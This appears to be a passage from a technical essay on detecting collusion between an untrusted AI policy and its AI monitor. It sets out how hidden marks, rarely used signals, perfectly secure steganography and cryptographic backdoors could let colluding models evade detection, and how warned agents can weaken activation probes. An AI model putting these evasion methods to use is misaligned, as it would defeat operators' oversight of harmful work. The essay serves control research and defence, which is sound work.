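detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + √(*D*/2)

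In Ghanem's example, if colluders keep the divergence to 0.005 nats per decision, no detector can beat chance by more than five percentage points on a single decision. After 445 independent decisions of that kind, the total is again 2.22 nats, so a small divergence hides a few attacks much better than it hides a long campaign.

### What the monitor knows and the operator doesn't

If the monitor had no more information than the operator, a mark that gives 0.001 nats of evidence would be useless to the monitor too. In the running example, the monitor needs a 10-bit mark, or 6.9 nats, to identify attacks reliably. Output collusion stays hidden only if the same mark gives the monitor strong evidence and the operator weak evidence.

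For example, suppose some property of the work has 1,000 values that are equally common in ordinary work, and the colluders use one of them as their mark. The monitor can check for that value, so finding it provides about 10 bits of evidence that the piece came from a colluder. The operator doesn't know which value is the mark, so a single piece provides no evidence of collusion, whatever its value.

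A year's record doesn't help much either. Each of the 1,000 values turns up about 100 times in 100,000 pieces. Ten attacks raise the count for one value to about 110, but chance alone usually takes the highest count above 130. Even if the operator is already counting the right property, the policy would have to make about 55 attacks before the operator had a 90% chance of noticing the excess.

But if the operator somehow learns the value, people could read all 110 or so pieces that have it and find the ten attacks among them.

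### Why rare marking makes detection so much worse

The figure of 2,225 pieces assumed that the policy marks everything, but only attacks need the mark. If the policy marks a small share *π* of its work, a faint mark's divergence per piece falls to about *π*² times its earlier value. Mixing in ordinary work multiplies the difference by *π*, and relative entropy grows with the square of a small difference.

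If the policy attacks on all 1,000 tasks each year that allow serious harm, which make up 1% of its work, the divergence drops from 0.001 to 0.0000001 nats per piece of work. The operator would then need at least 22 million pieces, or about 220 years of work, to detect it. With only ten attacks a year, the operator would need more than two million years.

Specialists call this effect the *square-root law*. According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a sender with *n* images to hide messages in must keep the total hidden payload proportional to √*n* to avoid almost certain detection. A sender with four times as many images can therefore hide only twice as much. This limit works against the sender in the long run, but in the running example the policy has only 1,000 tasks worth attacking, and it could put the faint mark on about 15,000 pieces a year before detection at the 1%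 and 90% standard became possible.

The law also depends on how one models the sender. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking it "with a pinch of salt", because under some reasonable models the hidden payload can grow in direct proportion to the traffic. The paper attributes the difference to disagreement over which hiding methods are realistic.

*Steganographer Identification* (2019) reports that a sender probably does best either by packing a hidden message into as few objects as possible or by spreading it as thinly as possible. Output collusion naturally takes the first approach, since honest work needs no mark. This makes it almost safe from statistical tests on the model's whole output, but each attack contains the full mark, so someone who reads an attack closely has the best chance of finding it.

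### When marked and ordinary work match exactly

A hiding method is *perfectly secure* if marked and ordinary work have the same probability distribution. The divergence between the two is then zero, and a detector that only reads the work can do no better than guessing, however long the record is.

The mark with 1,000 possible values was perfectly secure for one piece of work but not for repeated use, because the same value kept recurring. Two models that shared a secret key could vary the value from one piece to the next, so even a long series of attacks looked ordinary.

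Such methods exist in theory. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes one for sources with a finite memory, where each symbol depends only on a limited number of earlier ones. The designer needs to know nothing about the probabilities except an upper bound on that memory. The number of hidden bits can approach the entropy of the source, the most any method could achieve. The paper also shows that some assumption about the source is unavoidable. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* finds that in one simple binary case, requiring zero divergence doesn't reduce the amount a sender can hide.

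Some senders have no model of the source and can only draw samples from it. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (2008) proves that to hide *w* bits per document, such a sender must draw a number of samples proportional to at least 2ʷ. This makes long messages impractical, but a 10-bit mark takes only on the order of a thousand samples, and a one-bit signal takes very few.

In a dissertation on imperfect methods, Filler observes that every method built for real digital media, such as images, falls short of the theoretical ideal of perfect security. Language models may narrow the gap because they compute a probability for every word they might write next, whereas nobody knows the exact probabilities of a photograph. Anwar and colleagues think that modern generative models make exact matching increasingly practical.

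Models that never communicated have no shared key, so any other model with the same habits from training could read their mark. Even with a key, the mark is useful only if it changes the monitor's verdict, so an operator can look for its effect in the monitor's behaviour.

### Nobody knows what ordinary work looks like

All of these calculations assume that the warden knows the ordinary distribution. Anwar and colleagues argue that this assumption is circular for language models, because the operator must first decide which texts are innocent in order to collect samples of innocent text. Normal writing also varies so much between models and training methods that samples from one model may not work for another.

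Operators could look for odd writing, but this can miss hidden messages that read normally and flag strange phrasing that is a harmless leftover from training.

Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, tests a rough measure of oddness that compares how surprising a text is to two related language models. Across 300 texts with hidden messages, the average score fell from 1.65 to 1.34 after paraphrasing, a difference too large to be chance (*t* = 5.11). But the score fell in only 63.3% of individual pairs, where chance would give 50%.

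By a rough calculation, detecting a shift of that size 90% of the time, with 1% false alarms, would take about 150 pairs if every text had a hidden message. The shift would be very weak evidence about any single text. The comparison also uses paraphrased text to represent ordinary writing, and paraphrasing changes more than the hidden message. Models from one family did all the writing, reading and paraphrasing.

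Ghanem proposes a more elaborate detector for a harder setting, in which agents from many organisations work together and no organisation can inspect another's models. The detector combines five kinds of evidence: statistical dependence between agents' outputs and later outcomes, tests that shuffle the agents' identities, shifts in wording, timing, and patterns of tool use. It sets its alarm threshold using control episodes without collusion. Ghanem labels all the paper's detection rates as illustrative placeholders, so the paper offers a design and a theoretical limit but no measurements.

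The reference problem arises again with the control episodes. In Ghanem's planned experiments, these episodes are free of collusion by construction. An operator that trusts neither its policy nor its monitor has no such guarantee about its own records, and a detector calibrated on records that already contain collusion would learn to treat it as normal.

Ghanem also shows that if the colluders' messages are independent, a detector that observes half of them gets at most half of the total divergence. An operator running its own policy and monitor has an advantage here because it can keep every task, piece of work and verdict.

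In one situation, the reference is known almost exactly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a compromised server that smuggles out a model's weights (the numbers that define it) inside ordinary replies. A language model picks its words using random numbers, so a trusted machine with the same model and random seed can rerun the calculation and check each word. The check has to tolerate small mismatches caused by hardware differences. For one 30-billion-parameter model, it cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it, which would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200.

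Rerunning the model can expose a server's tampering because the rerun shows what the model would have written. In output collusion the model itself chooses to write the mark, so a faithful rerun would reproduce it. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which offers no defence if leaking the weights is the model's intended behaviour.

### What a suspected reader gains from the text

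Anwar and colleagues get around the missing reference by looking at what readers can do with a text. Hidden information helps a reader who can decode it more than a reader who can't. They compare the suspected *receiver* with a *sentinel*, a trusted outsider of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both answer the same set of questions, once with the text and once without it. Each reader's gain is

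*I* = score with the text − score without it

The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's gain minus the outsider's. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

1 − *I*(outsider) / *I*(receiver)

This is the fraction of the receiver's benefit that the outsider can't get. It is 0 if both benefit equally and 1 if the outsider gets nothing.

In the running example, the question might be whether a harmful piece of work is a real attack or a seeded test. If there are equal numbers of each, guessing is right half the time. A monitor that knows the 1-in-1,000 mark would be right 99.95% of the time, while an outsider that can't see it would be right 50% of the time, so the normalised gap would be 1. The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, so one decisive bit can produce as large a gap as a long secret message. This makes the method well suited to marks.

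Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models they had trained to reason in code. In one experiment, the models tracked a series of coin flips. One version used no code, one a small code and one a larger code. Reading its own reasoning raised the large-code version's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The small-code version gained 37 points from the same text, a normalised gap of 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for the version that knew no code and about zero for an identical copy of the large-code version.

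The size of the gap was hard to predict from what the outsider knew. The gap was 0.70 when the small-code version was the receiver and the version with no code was the outsider. The outsider lacked two code words both in that comparison and in the one with a gap of 0.29.

An outsider's general ability also affects the result. In another experiment, when only a little of the text was disguised, a weaker outsider benefited more than the receiver because it needed more help with the questions. This made the gap, the receiver's benefit minus the outsider's, negative. Giving an outsider more time to reason shrank the gap, partly because the outsider sometimes worked out the code.

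Choosing an outsider is difficult in untrusted monitoring. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, outsiders based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than outsiders based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from one family may partly understand each other's codes, or that the newer model's stricter safeguards interfered. If a policy and a monitor share a mark because they were trained the same way, a third copy would probably share it too, and the gap would vanish. An unrelated model avoids that problem, but the gap could reflect a difference in ability. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several outsiders, since a gap that persists with strong ones is better evidence of a hidden message.

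A zero gap doesn't rule out collusion either. In the loan experiment with hidden nationality, the untrained outsider could respond to the summary's tone as well as the trained model could, so by this definition nothing was hidden. A monitor could still use an open signal like that to collude, and an operator who looked only at the gap would miss it.

Detection also depends on asking the right questions. When the models used one set of disguised texts to answer mathematics questions, there was almost no gap, because the numbers were still readable. The same kind of disguise produced a large gap when the models had to say whether the writer had mentioned being tested. An operator investigating collusion would want to ask about real attacks, but it has few confirmed cases.

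A colluding monitor could also answer badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues think this is hard, because a monitor that ignores the text completely would look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, the monitor would have to do about as well as the outsider, and the operator can keep the outsider's identity secret or use several outsiders.

Anwar and colleagues describe a different comparison that Anthropic has tried. Anthropic collected a model's written reasoning, had another model paraphrase it, and trained a base model separately on the original and paraphrased versions. If the base model learns more from the originals, they may contain a hidden code. But either result is hard to interpret, because the base model may learn less from the paraphrases if paraphrasing removed useful reasoning, and a code may go undetected if paraphrasing left it intact or the base model failed to learn it.

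A more direct experiment is to have the monitor judge both the original work and a rewritten copy, and this needs no labelled attacks to start. If rewriting removes the mark 80% of the time, the monitor will pass the original of a marked attack and flag the copy with probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that ten marked attacks produce no such split is less than one in a million, but a mark that always survives rewriting would never produce one. An honest monitor will also sometimes judge the two versions differently, so a person has to read each disputed piece.

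### Errors that depend on the task

Unlike output collusion, pure input collusion doesn't need a secret key to be hard to detect, because its attacks can look exactly like other harmful work on the same task.

The evidence is in the monitor's errors, so the operator can group its seeded tests by feature and check whether the monitor misses too many in any group.

Suppose the operator lists 1,000 candidate features, each present on 1% of tasks, and an honest monitor misses 5% of harmful work whatever the task. On a given feature, three misses out of three would happen by chance once in 8,000 times. Multiplying by the 1,000 features searched, which is the standard *Bonferroni correction*, gives a probability of up to 12.5% that this happens on at least one feature, so three out of three is not strong evidence of collusion. Four misses out of four would happen by chance once in 160,000 times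 on a given feature. The same correction raises that to about 0.6%, which is still low enough to make four out of four strong evidence.

The operator doesn't have to target its tests at tasks with the colluders' feature. Out of 670 random tests, an average of 6.7 fall on such tasks, and there is a 90% probability that at least four do. The monitor misses all of these. The operator would need about 4,850 tests to notice the change in the overall miss rate.

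A longer list of candidate features requires relatively few extra tests. With a million candidates, the operator needs six misses out of six, which takes about 930 random tests. That is only about 40% more than for a list a thousandth as long. The number of tests rises in proportion to the feature's rarity. With the shorter list, a feature that appears on 0.1% of tasks takes about 6,700 tests.

Combinations of features are harder to detect. If the colluders rely on two independent features appearing together, each on 1% of tasks, the combination appears once in 10,000 tasks. The operator has about half a million pairs to search and needs around 93,000 tests, nearly one for every task in the year. But relying on such a rare combination also limits the colluders. At the rates in the running example, they get about one opportunity in ten years to do serious harm.

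The monitor could also pass harmful work on only half of the tasks with the feature. Its miss rate across all tasks with the feature would be about 52%, and the operator would need roughly 1,900 random tests instead of 670. But the policy's attacks would succeed only about half the time, and one failed attack could end the scheme. A listed feature that only roughly matches the real one would similarly weaken the evidence.

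An operator that tests for a list of features will miss any feature that isn't on the list and doesn't resemble anything on it. If the operator keeps the tasks and verdicts, it can search them again when it thinks of new features. But it should correct for the number of features it has ever tried, or it will eventually find a chance pattern in an honest monitor's errors.

The test may give a significant result even if the monitor is honest, because it is unrealistic to assume that the monitor misses 5% of harmful work on every kind of task. If an honest monitor misses half of the harmful work on some difficult kind of task, it will miss all four of four harmful pieces of work there one time in 16. A significant result therefore shows that the monitor's errors depend on the task, but not why.

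An experiment can narrow this down. The operator shows the monitor one harmful piece of work with two versions of the task that differ only in the suspected feature. If the feature has nothing to do with whether the work is harmful, an honest monitor has no good reason to change its verdict, though it might still do so because of an irrelevant bias. The operator should then have people read what the policy has been submitting on tasks with that feature, which is about 1,000 pieces a year in the running example. If harmful work turns up mostly on those tasks, a coincidence between the two models becomes hard to believe.

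Attacks discovered in other ways, for instance through the damage they did, are very informative about both kinds of collusion. If an operator checks 1,000 independent candidate features, each present in 1% of tasks, the chance that three unrelated attacks all share at least one is about 0.1%. The chance is the same for marks if the operator compares 1,000 properties of the work, each with 1,000 equally common values. An operator with three confirmed attacks and a good list of features and properties can therefore find a fixed mark at least as easily as a shared feature.

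### Triggers that nobody can find

The search above works only if the operator can list and recognise the features. Cryptographers have studied the worst case, in which someone plants a *backdoor*, a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. A colluding monitor would look much the same from outside as a backdoored model, since it behaves honestly until the signal appears.

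Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model works well, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can make tiny changes to any application so that the model approves it.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. First, if secure digital signatures exist, any model can be backdoored so that someone with limited computing power who can only query it cannot find even one input on which it differs from the original. Second, certain simple kinds of network can be given a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone who can read the whole model and its training data, assuming that particular problems in lattice mathematics and statistics are as hard as researchers believe.

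These backdoors are closer to output collusion than to input collusion, because someone with the key triggers them by making a small change to the input. The monitor's input includes the policy's work, so a policy with the key could make the change there. Seeded tests would be useless against such a monitor, no matter how many the operator ran. With the signature-based version, someone who has seen triggered inputs still can't produce a new one, so even after catching a marked attack, the operator couldn't make its own marked tests. These backdoors can also survive further training.

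The proof that backdoors can be undetectable doesn't apply to a feature that occurs naturally on 1% of tasks. Ordinary inputs must almost never trigger such a backdoor, or random testing would reveal it. Input collusion needs a trigger that does appear in ordinary inputs, because the policy relies on the feature occurring naturally.

Whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it appears is a separate question. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a game about functions with yes-or-no outputs.

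1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function *f*.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer from *f* on the trigger but differs from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. It can read the full description of the function.

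If computing power is unlimited, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of functions that the attacker can choose from. This measure of the class's flexibility is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. To do so, the defender uses other inputs to predict what the function should answer on this one, repeats this several times with fresh samples, and raises the alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the actual answer.

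For a monitor that colludes on 1% of seeded tests, ε is a little under 0.01, so the guarantee would require a VC dimension well below 100. A network with billions of parameters almost certainly has a far higher one. The theorem therefore gives no assurance against a common feature, though random tests can find one. Random tests have almost no chance of finding a trigger that appears once in a trillion inputs, but the theorem could help a defender with unlimited computing power against such a trigger.

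Detection is harder for real defenders because their computing power is limited. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently, but not for general circuits of reasonable size, assuming that certain methods of scrambling programs are secure. Decision trees fall between these cases. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check for a trigger in the time it takes to run the tree once, which is easier than learning the tree.

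Other researchers try to repair the model's answers without recognising the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to the input before the model reads it, much as an operator might rewrite the work. This requires a known limit on how large the attacker's changes can be, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes. Christiano and colleagues describe a concurrent 2024 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan that only requires the defender's answers to be accurate on average. It gives efficient methods for functions that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial, which are much simpler than a language model.

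The positive results from Christiano and colleagues also depend on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, it could reduce the defender to guessing even in a class with a VC dimension of 1. A policy and a monitor choose their own signal, so these results don't directly apply to them. But if the two have never communicated, they need a focal point, a signal that each expects the other to choose. An operator could ask other models of the same family what they would choose and put their answers at the top of its list of candidate signals.

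## Countermeasures that work on both kinds

Asking related models which signal they would choose helps only if their answers include the signal the colluding models use. An operator can also make collusion harder without knowing what the signal is or whether it appears in the task or the work.

### A monitor from a different model

The simplest countermeasure is to use a monitor that isn't a copy of the policy. Copies have the same tendencies, which helps them settle on the same feature or mark without communicating. In the experiments on focal points, models from the same family likewise coordinated better. An unrelated monitor is less likely to look for the signal the policy uses, and it may not share the policy's goal of making the attack succeed.

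In the running example, the two models had a 40% chance of settling on the same signal. Suppose an unrelated monitor cuts this to 10%. The probability that the policy's first attack passes then falls from 0.43 to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145. If a successful attack is worth 1 to the policy, a run of ten attacks is worth trying only if the penalty for detection is less than about 1.2, down from 6.7.

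The 10% is an assumption, because nobody seems to have measured how often unrelated models would choose the same signal. Researchers have much better evidence on how often models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the two answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

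Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so these figures don't directly give the chance that two models would choose the same signal. But they show that models from different companies are more alike than an operator might hope. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

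More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for whether they came from the same company. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 percentage points more often, while sharing a company added only 2.2 points. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a company mattered more, adding 6.6 points compared with 1.4 for accuracy.

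Similarity also affects how models judge each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure it as agreement beyond what two models' accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, they are 9 percentage points above that level, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each answer.

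Nine models then graded written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. This was partly because the similar models were often more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and score remained after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A monitor with no known relation to the policy could therefore still score its work too highly if the two models make similar mistakes.

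Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second dataset, about response safety, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

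Choosing a monitor from a different company made little difference. Among the six frontier models in the study, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a frontier model with a much weaker open-weight model lowered the correlation to 0.07.

### Shared mistakes without collusion

These shared errors are blind spots, so they don't count as collusion. Even models with little in common can make the same mistakes if some questions are hard for everyone. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items in one dataset on which all 32 judges disagreed with the human answer. Independent errors would produce far fewer than one such item, but the paper notes that some items being harder than others could also cause this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors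 even between language models and a different kind of automated judge, and could not separate the possible causes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate difficulty from other causes. Nine judges from seven model families answered questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli measured difficulty by the disagreement among 100 human annotators. On the main dataset, the judges' majority vote was right 72% of the time, 22 percentage points below what independent judges would achieve. Difficulty explained only 7% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Many of the questions are debatable, though, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority.

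Whatever the cause, shared errors matter to an operator that adds a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. If both monitors miss a share *p* of harmful work and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 5% and independent errors, this is 0.25%. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, it is about 2.9%, nearly 12 times as high. More monitors don't solve the problem. Kohli uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *n* correlated votes are worth:

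*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that figure above 2.6.

A weaker second monitor might look better because its errors are so different. Suppose it misses 30% of harmful work, with a correlation of 0.07. By the same kind of calculation, the two monitors together miss about 2.2%, slightly less than the two strong ones. But this holds only while the first monitor is honest. If it colludes, the operator depends entirely on the second, which misses 30% of attacks if it is weak and 5% if it is strong. An operator worried about collusion should therefore prefer the strong one, despite the correlation. (These correlations come from choosing between responses, not from looking for attacks, so the percentages are rough.)

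Shared errors can help an operator investigate a suspicious result. In the earlier search for a shared feature, four misses out of four could mean that the monitor was colluding or that honest monitors find that kind of task difficult. The operator can give the same four tests to an unrelated monitor. Suppose an honest monitor misses half of such tests. If both monitors are honest and their errors are independent, the first will miss all four and the second will flag all four about once in 256 times. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, this will happen only about once in 6,800 times. The same result is therefore more suspicious when honest monitors tend to make the same errors. It still isn't proof of collusion, because the first monitor may have a blind spot that the second lacks.

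### Making a bribe hard to price

A second approach is to keep the two sides uncertain about each other. In *Making Corruption Harder*, the economists Ortner and Chassang (2017) study this approach in a setting where an agent can commit a crime and then bribe an inspector to destroy the evidence. The inspector's employer sometimes discovers that the inspector lied and stops paying the inspector's wage.

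For example, suppose a factory owner gains $50 by dumping waste and would lose $100 if prosecuted. An inspector who covers this up has a 50% chance of losing their wage. If the wage is $100, the inspector expects to lose $50, so the owner would have to pay a bribe of at least $50, which is the whole profit from dumping. Any lower wage would leave the owner a profit, so a fixed wage has to be $100 to prevent the crime.

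Now suppose the employer pays half the inspectors $100 and the other half nothing, and tells only the inspector which wage applies. A token bribe works half the time, and the owner gains 50 − 0.5 × 100 = 0 on average. A bribe of just over $50 always works but costs more than the crime earns. The owner has no profitable offer, and the average wage has fallen to $50.

The employer can do better still by choosing wages between $0 and $100 so that any bribe leaves the owner with nothing. For this to hold, the probability that an inspector accepts a bribe of *b* dollars must be 50/(100 − *b*), which lowers the average wage to about $31.

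In this example, the inspectors differ only in their pay. Real inspectors also differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and only they know by how much. Ortner and Chassang show that the benefit of random pay depends on how this dislike is distributed. Random pay gives some inspectors more reason to refuse a bribe and others less. If most inspectors have weak scruples and progressively fewer have stronger ones, the employer gains more from the first group than it loses from the second. If stronger scruples are progressively more common, the opposite holds and a fixed wage is better. (In mathematical terms, the cumulative distribution is concave in the first case and convex in the second.)

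The employer usually doesn't know the shape of this distribution, and can't tell from the number of crime reports whether a new pay scheme works. Reports can fall because there is less crime or because more inspectors are taking bribes. An operator whose monitor flags less work than before faces the same problem. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing inspectors who already receive different wages. If the employer shifts the mix of wages slightly toward those at which inspectors report more crime, while keeping the average the same, crime should fall.

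von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018), in *Sweet Lemons*, go further and design payments that prevent collusion whatever the two sides privately know beforehand. The organisation secretly tells the supervisor that one particular report will earn a bonus, and the agent pays a penalty if the supervisor and agent both make that report. An agent who wants a false report doesn't know whether it is the one with the bonus. A supervisor who knows that it is will accept almost any offer, but that is the supervisor the agent least wants to deal with. It works like the used-car market, where buyers suspect that the sellers most eager to sell have the worst cars. With the right payments, no bribe is attractive to both sides. This requires that the two can't make a bribe depend on what the organisation later pays them.

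### When the monitor needs no bribe

Both schemes work by keeping the policy and the monitor from agreeing on what the monitor gets for passing an attack. They don't help if both models want the attack to succeed, because the monitor then passes it for the sake of the result and has no reason to hold out for a better offer. In a fresh session without a private channel, the policy couldn't make an offer anyway.

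Giving such a monitor private information could backfire. Suppose the operator tells the monitor, but not the policy, how carefully it will check the monitor's verdicts that day. A monitor that shares the policy's aim can pass attacks when checks are light and flag them when checks are heavy to protect its reputation. The pair can't be worse off, because the monitor can always ignore the information. An operator worried that the two models share an aim should therefore hide the level of scrutiny from both.

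Private incentives might still help in a mixed case, where the monitor wants the attack to succeed but also wants to avoid being replaced. The operator would then have to make the monitor's expected loss from a false pass larger than the value of the attack to the monitor. The operator doesn't know either amount, and may not know whether the monitor cares about being replaced.

Uncertainty about who the monitor is seems to carry over better. Ortner and Chassang point out that paying two different wages amounts to creating an elite group of inspectors who are harder to corrupt. They compare this to an operation in New York City in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes. An AI operator could similarly send a random share *h* of the policy's work to an honest monitor without letting the policy know which pieces. If the usual monitor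 always colludes and the honest one misses 5%, an attack passes with probability

(1 − *h*) + 0.05*h* = 1 − 0.95*h*

If detection is ten times as bad for a policy as success is good, attacking is worthwhile only with at least a 10/11 chance of success. The operator can deter this policy by sending about 10% of the work to the honest monitor. If the policy gives detection and success equal weight, deterrence requires sending about 53%. If the policy attacks anyway under a 10% check, each attack has a 0.905 chance of escaping detection, so the chance that ten in a row all escape is 0.905¹⁰, or about 37%.

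Sending a random share of the work to an honest monitor counters both input and output collusion, because an honest monitor ignores both the input feature and the output mark that colluding models use as signals. The honest monitor could be a person. Sending people 10% of all work would mean 10,000 pieces a year, but 10% of the tasks that allow serious harm is only about 100. The random checks deter the policy only if it expects them to happen. It must also be unable to tell from the task which monitor will read the work, since it would otherwise attack only when the usual monitor was going to read it.

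Hiding the policy's identity from the monitor is less effective. If two policies share the work and only one colludes, the monitor may not know whose output it is reading, but the colluder can identify itself with a mark.

### Reading the models' internal activations

Neither measure above requires access to the models' internals. An operator that runs the models itself can also examine their *activations*, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. A *probe* is a small classifier that checks those numbers for a pattern. When a monitor knowingly passes an attack, its activations should differ in some way from those it produces when it makes an honest mistake, whether the signal came from the task or from the work.

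*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tested this idea on groups of agents and introduced a benchmark called NARCBench. The paper's probes distinguished colluding agents from honest ones in four open-weight models. Performance is again measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. According to Mohsin and Rahman, the probes scored close to 1 when combined into a single score for a whole group.

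Mohsin and Rahman suspected that the probes were only detecting the instruction to collude. Every colluder in the benchmark had this instruction and no honest agent did, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising it, even if the probe couldn't tell whether the agent intended to follow it.

In a new benchmark, groups of three to eight agents, all played by Qwen3-14B, discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote. Some agents get a secret instruction to push the worse option. Others get the same instruction plus a sentence saying that they have decided not to go along, and they refuse. The published type of probe failed to separate colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. A rebuilt version of AcMAS, a second published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

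Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe whose honest examples included refusers. It separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and had the model process the same public replies again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. In repeat tests with two other models and a code-review task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. They had not trained the probe on contexts with the instruction cut out, which may explain part of the drop. The probe also flagged 59% of the groups whose colluders had the instruction but never acted on it.

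To train a probe to detect the decision to collude, the researchers gave every agent the same instruction and let each one choose whether to join. The probe can't rely on the instruction, because the agents that refused had received it too. The table compares this probe with the stronger one trained on instructed agents.

| Test | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
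| --- | --- | --- |
| Colluders against refusers, instruction present (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders against refusers, instruction removed (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Collusion attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |
| Goal trained into the weights (AUROC) | 0.995 | 0.93 |
| Groups with a trained-in goal that the probe flags at its original threshold | 100% | 14% |

The free-choice probe is better at detecting the decision, but even with the instruction still present, its best version catches only 45% of attempts. That version was also trained on honest coordinators. More training examples didn't help.

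In the running example, with a 1% false alarm rate on 100,000 checks, the probe would raise about 1,000 false alarms a year and catch four or five of ten attacks. People would have to read more than 200 pieces of work to find each attack. If the operator used the probe only on the 1,000 tasks that allow serious harm, it would raise a manageable ten or so false alarms and catch the same four or five attacks. If the probe's misses were independent, it would catch at least one of the ten attacks more than 99% of the time.

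### A goal without an instruction

A misaligned monitor's aims would come from training, so it would probably have no instruction to collude. The last two rows of the table are therefore the most relevant to untrusted monitoring. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one version of the model on replies from colluders, with the instruction removed so that the goal was in the weights, and another on replies from honest coordinators. Both probes ranked the agents with the trained-in goal well above the honest ones, even in messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public.

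The alarm thresholds worked less well. At its original setting, the probe trained on instructed agents flagged every group with a trained-in goal, but also 21% to 28% of the honest groups. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with the goal. An operator would have to reset the threshold using work known to be honest, which is difficult to get from an untrusted monitor. A monitor that always has the goal might score high on every check, so its record would contain no honest baseline.

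Unlike a careful colluder, the fine-tuned agents also voted openly for the target. The probe may have detected traces of their training replies rather than a goal. When Mohsin and Rahman applied it to collusion that arose without instruction, in the mutual-review study by Shi and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. A simple word count reached 0.89 because those agents discussed the collusion openly.

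More encouragingly, Mohsin and Rahman cite work in which probes caught "sleeper agents", models trained to switch to harmful behaviour when they saw a trigger, much as a colluding monitor would. But they also cite a model that evaded probes after researchers trained it to believe in its harmful goal.

Warnings can also weaken a probe. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their internal state, the share of attempts the probe caught at a fixed threshold fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Most of the loss came from a general drop in scores, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it. They didn't test agents trained to beat the probe.

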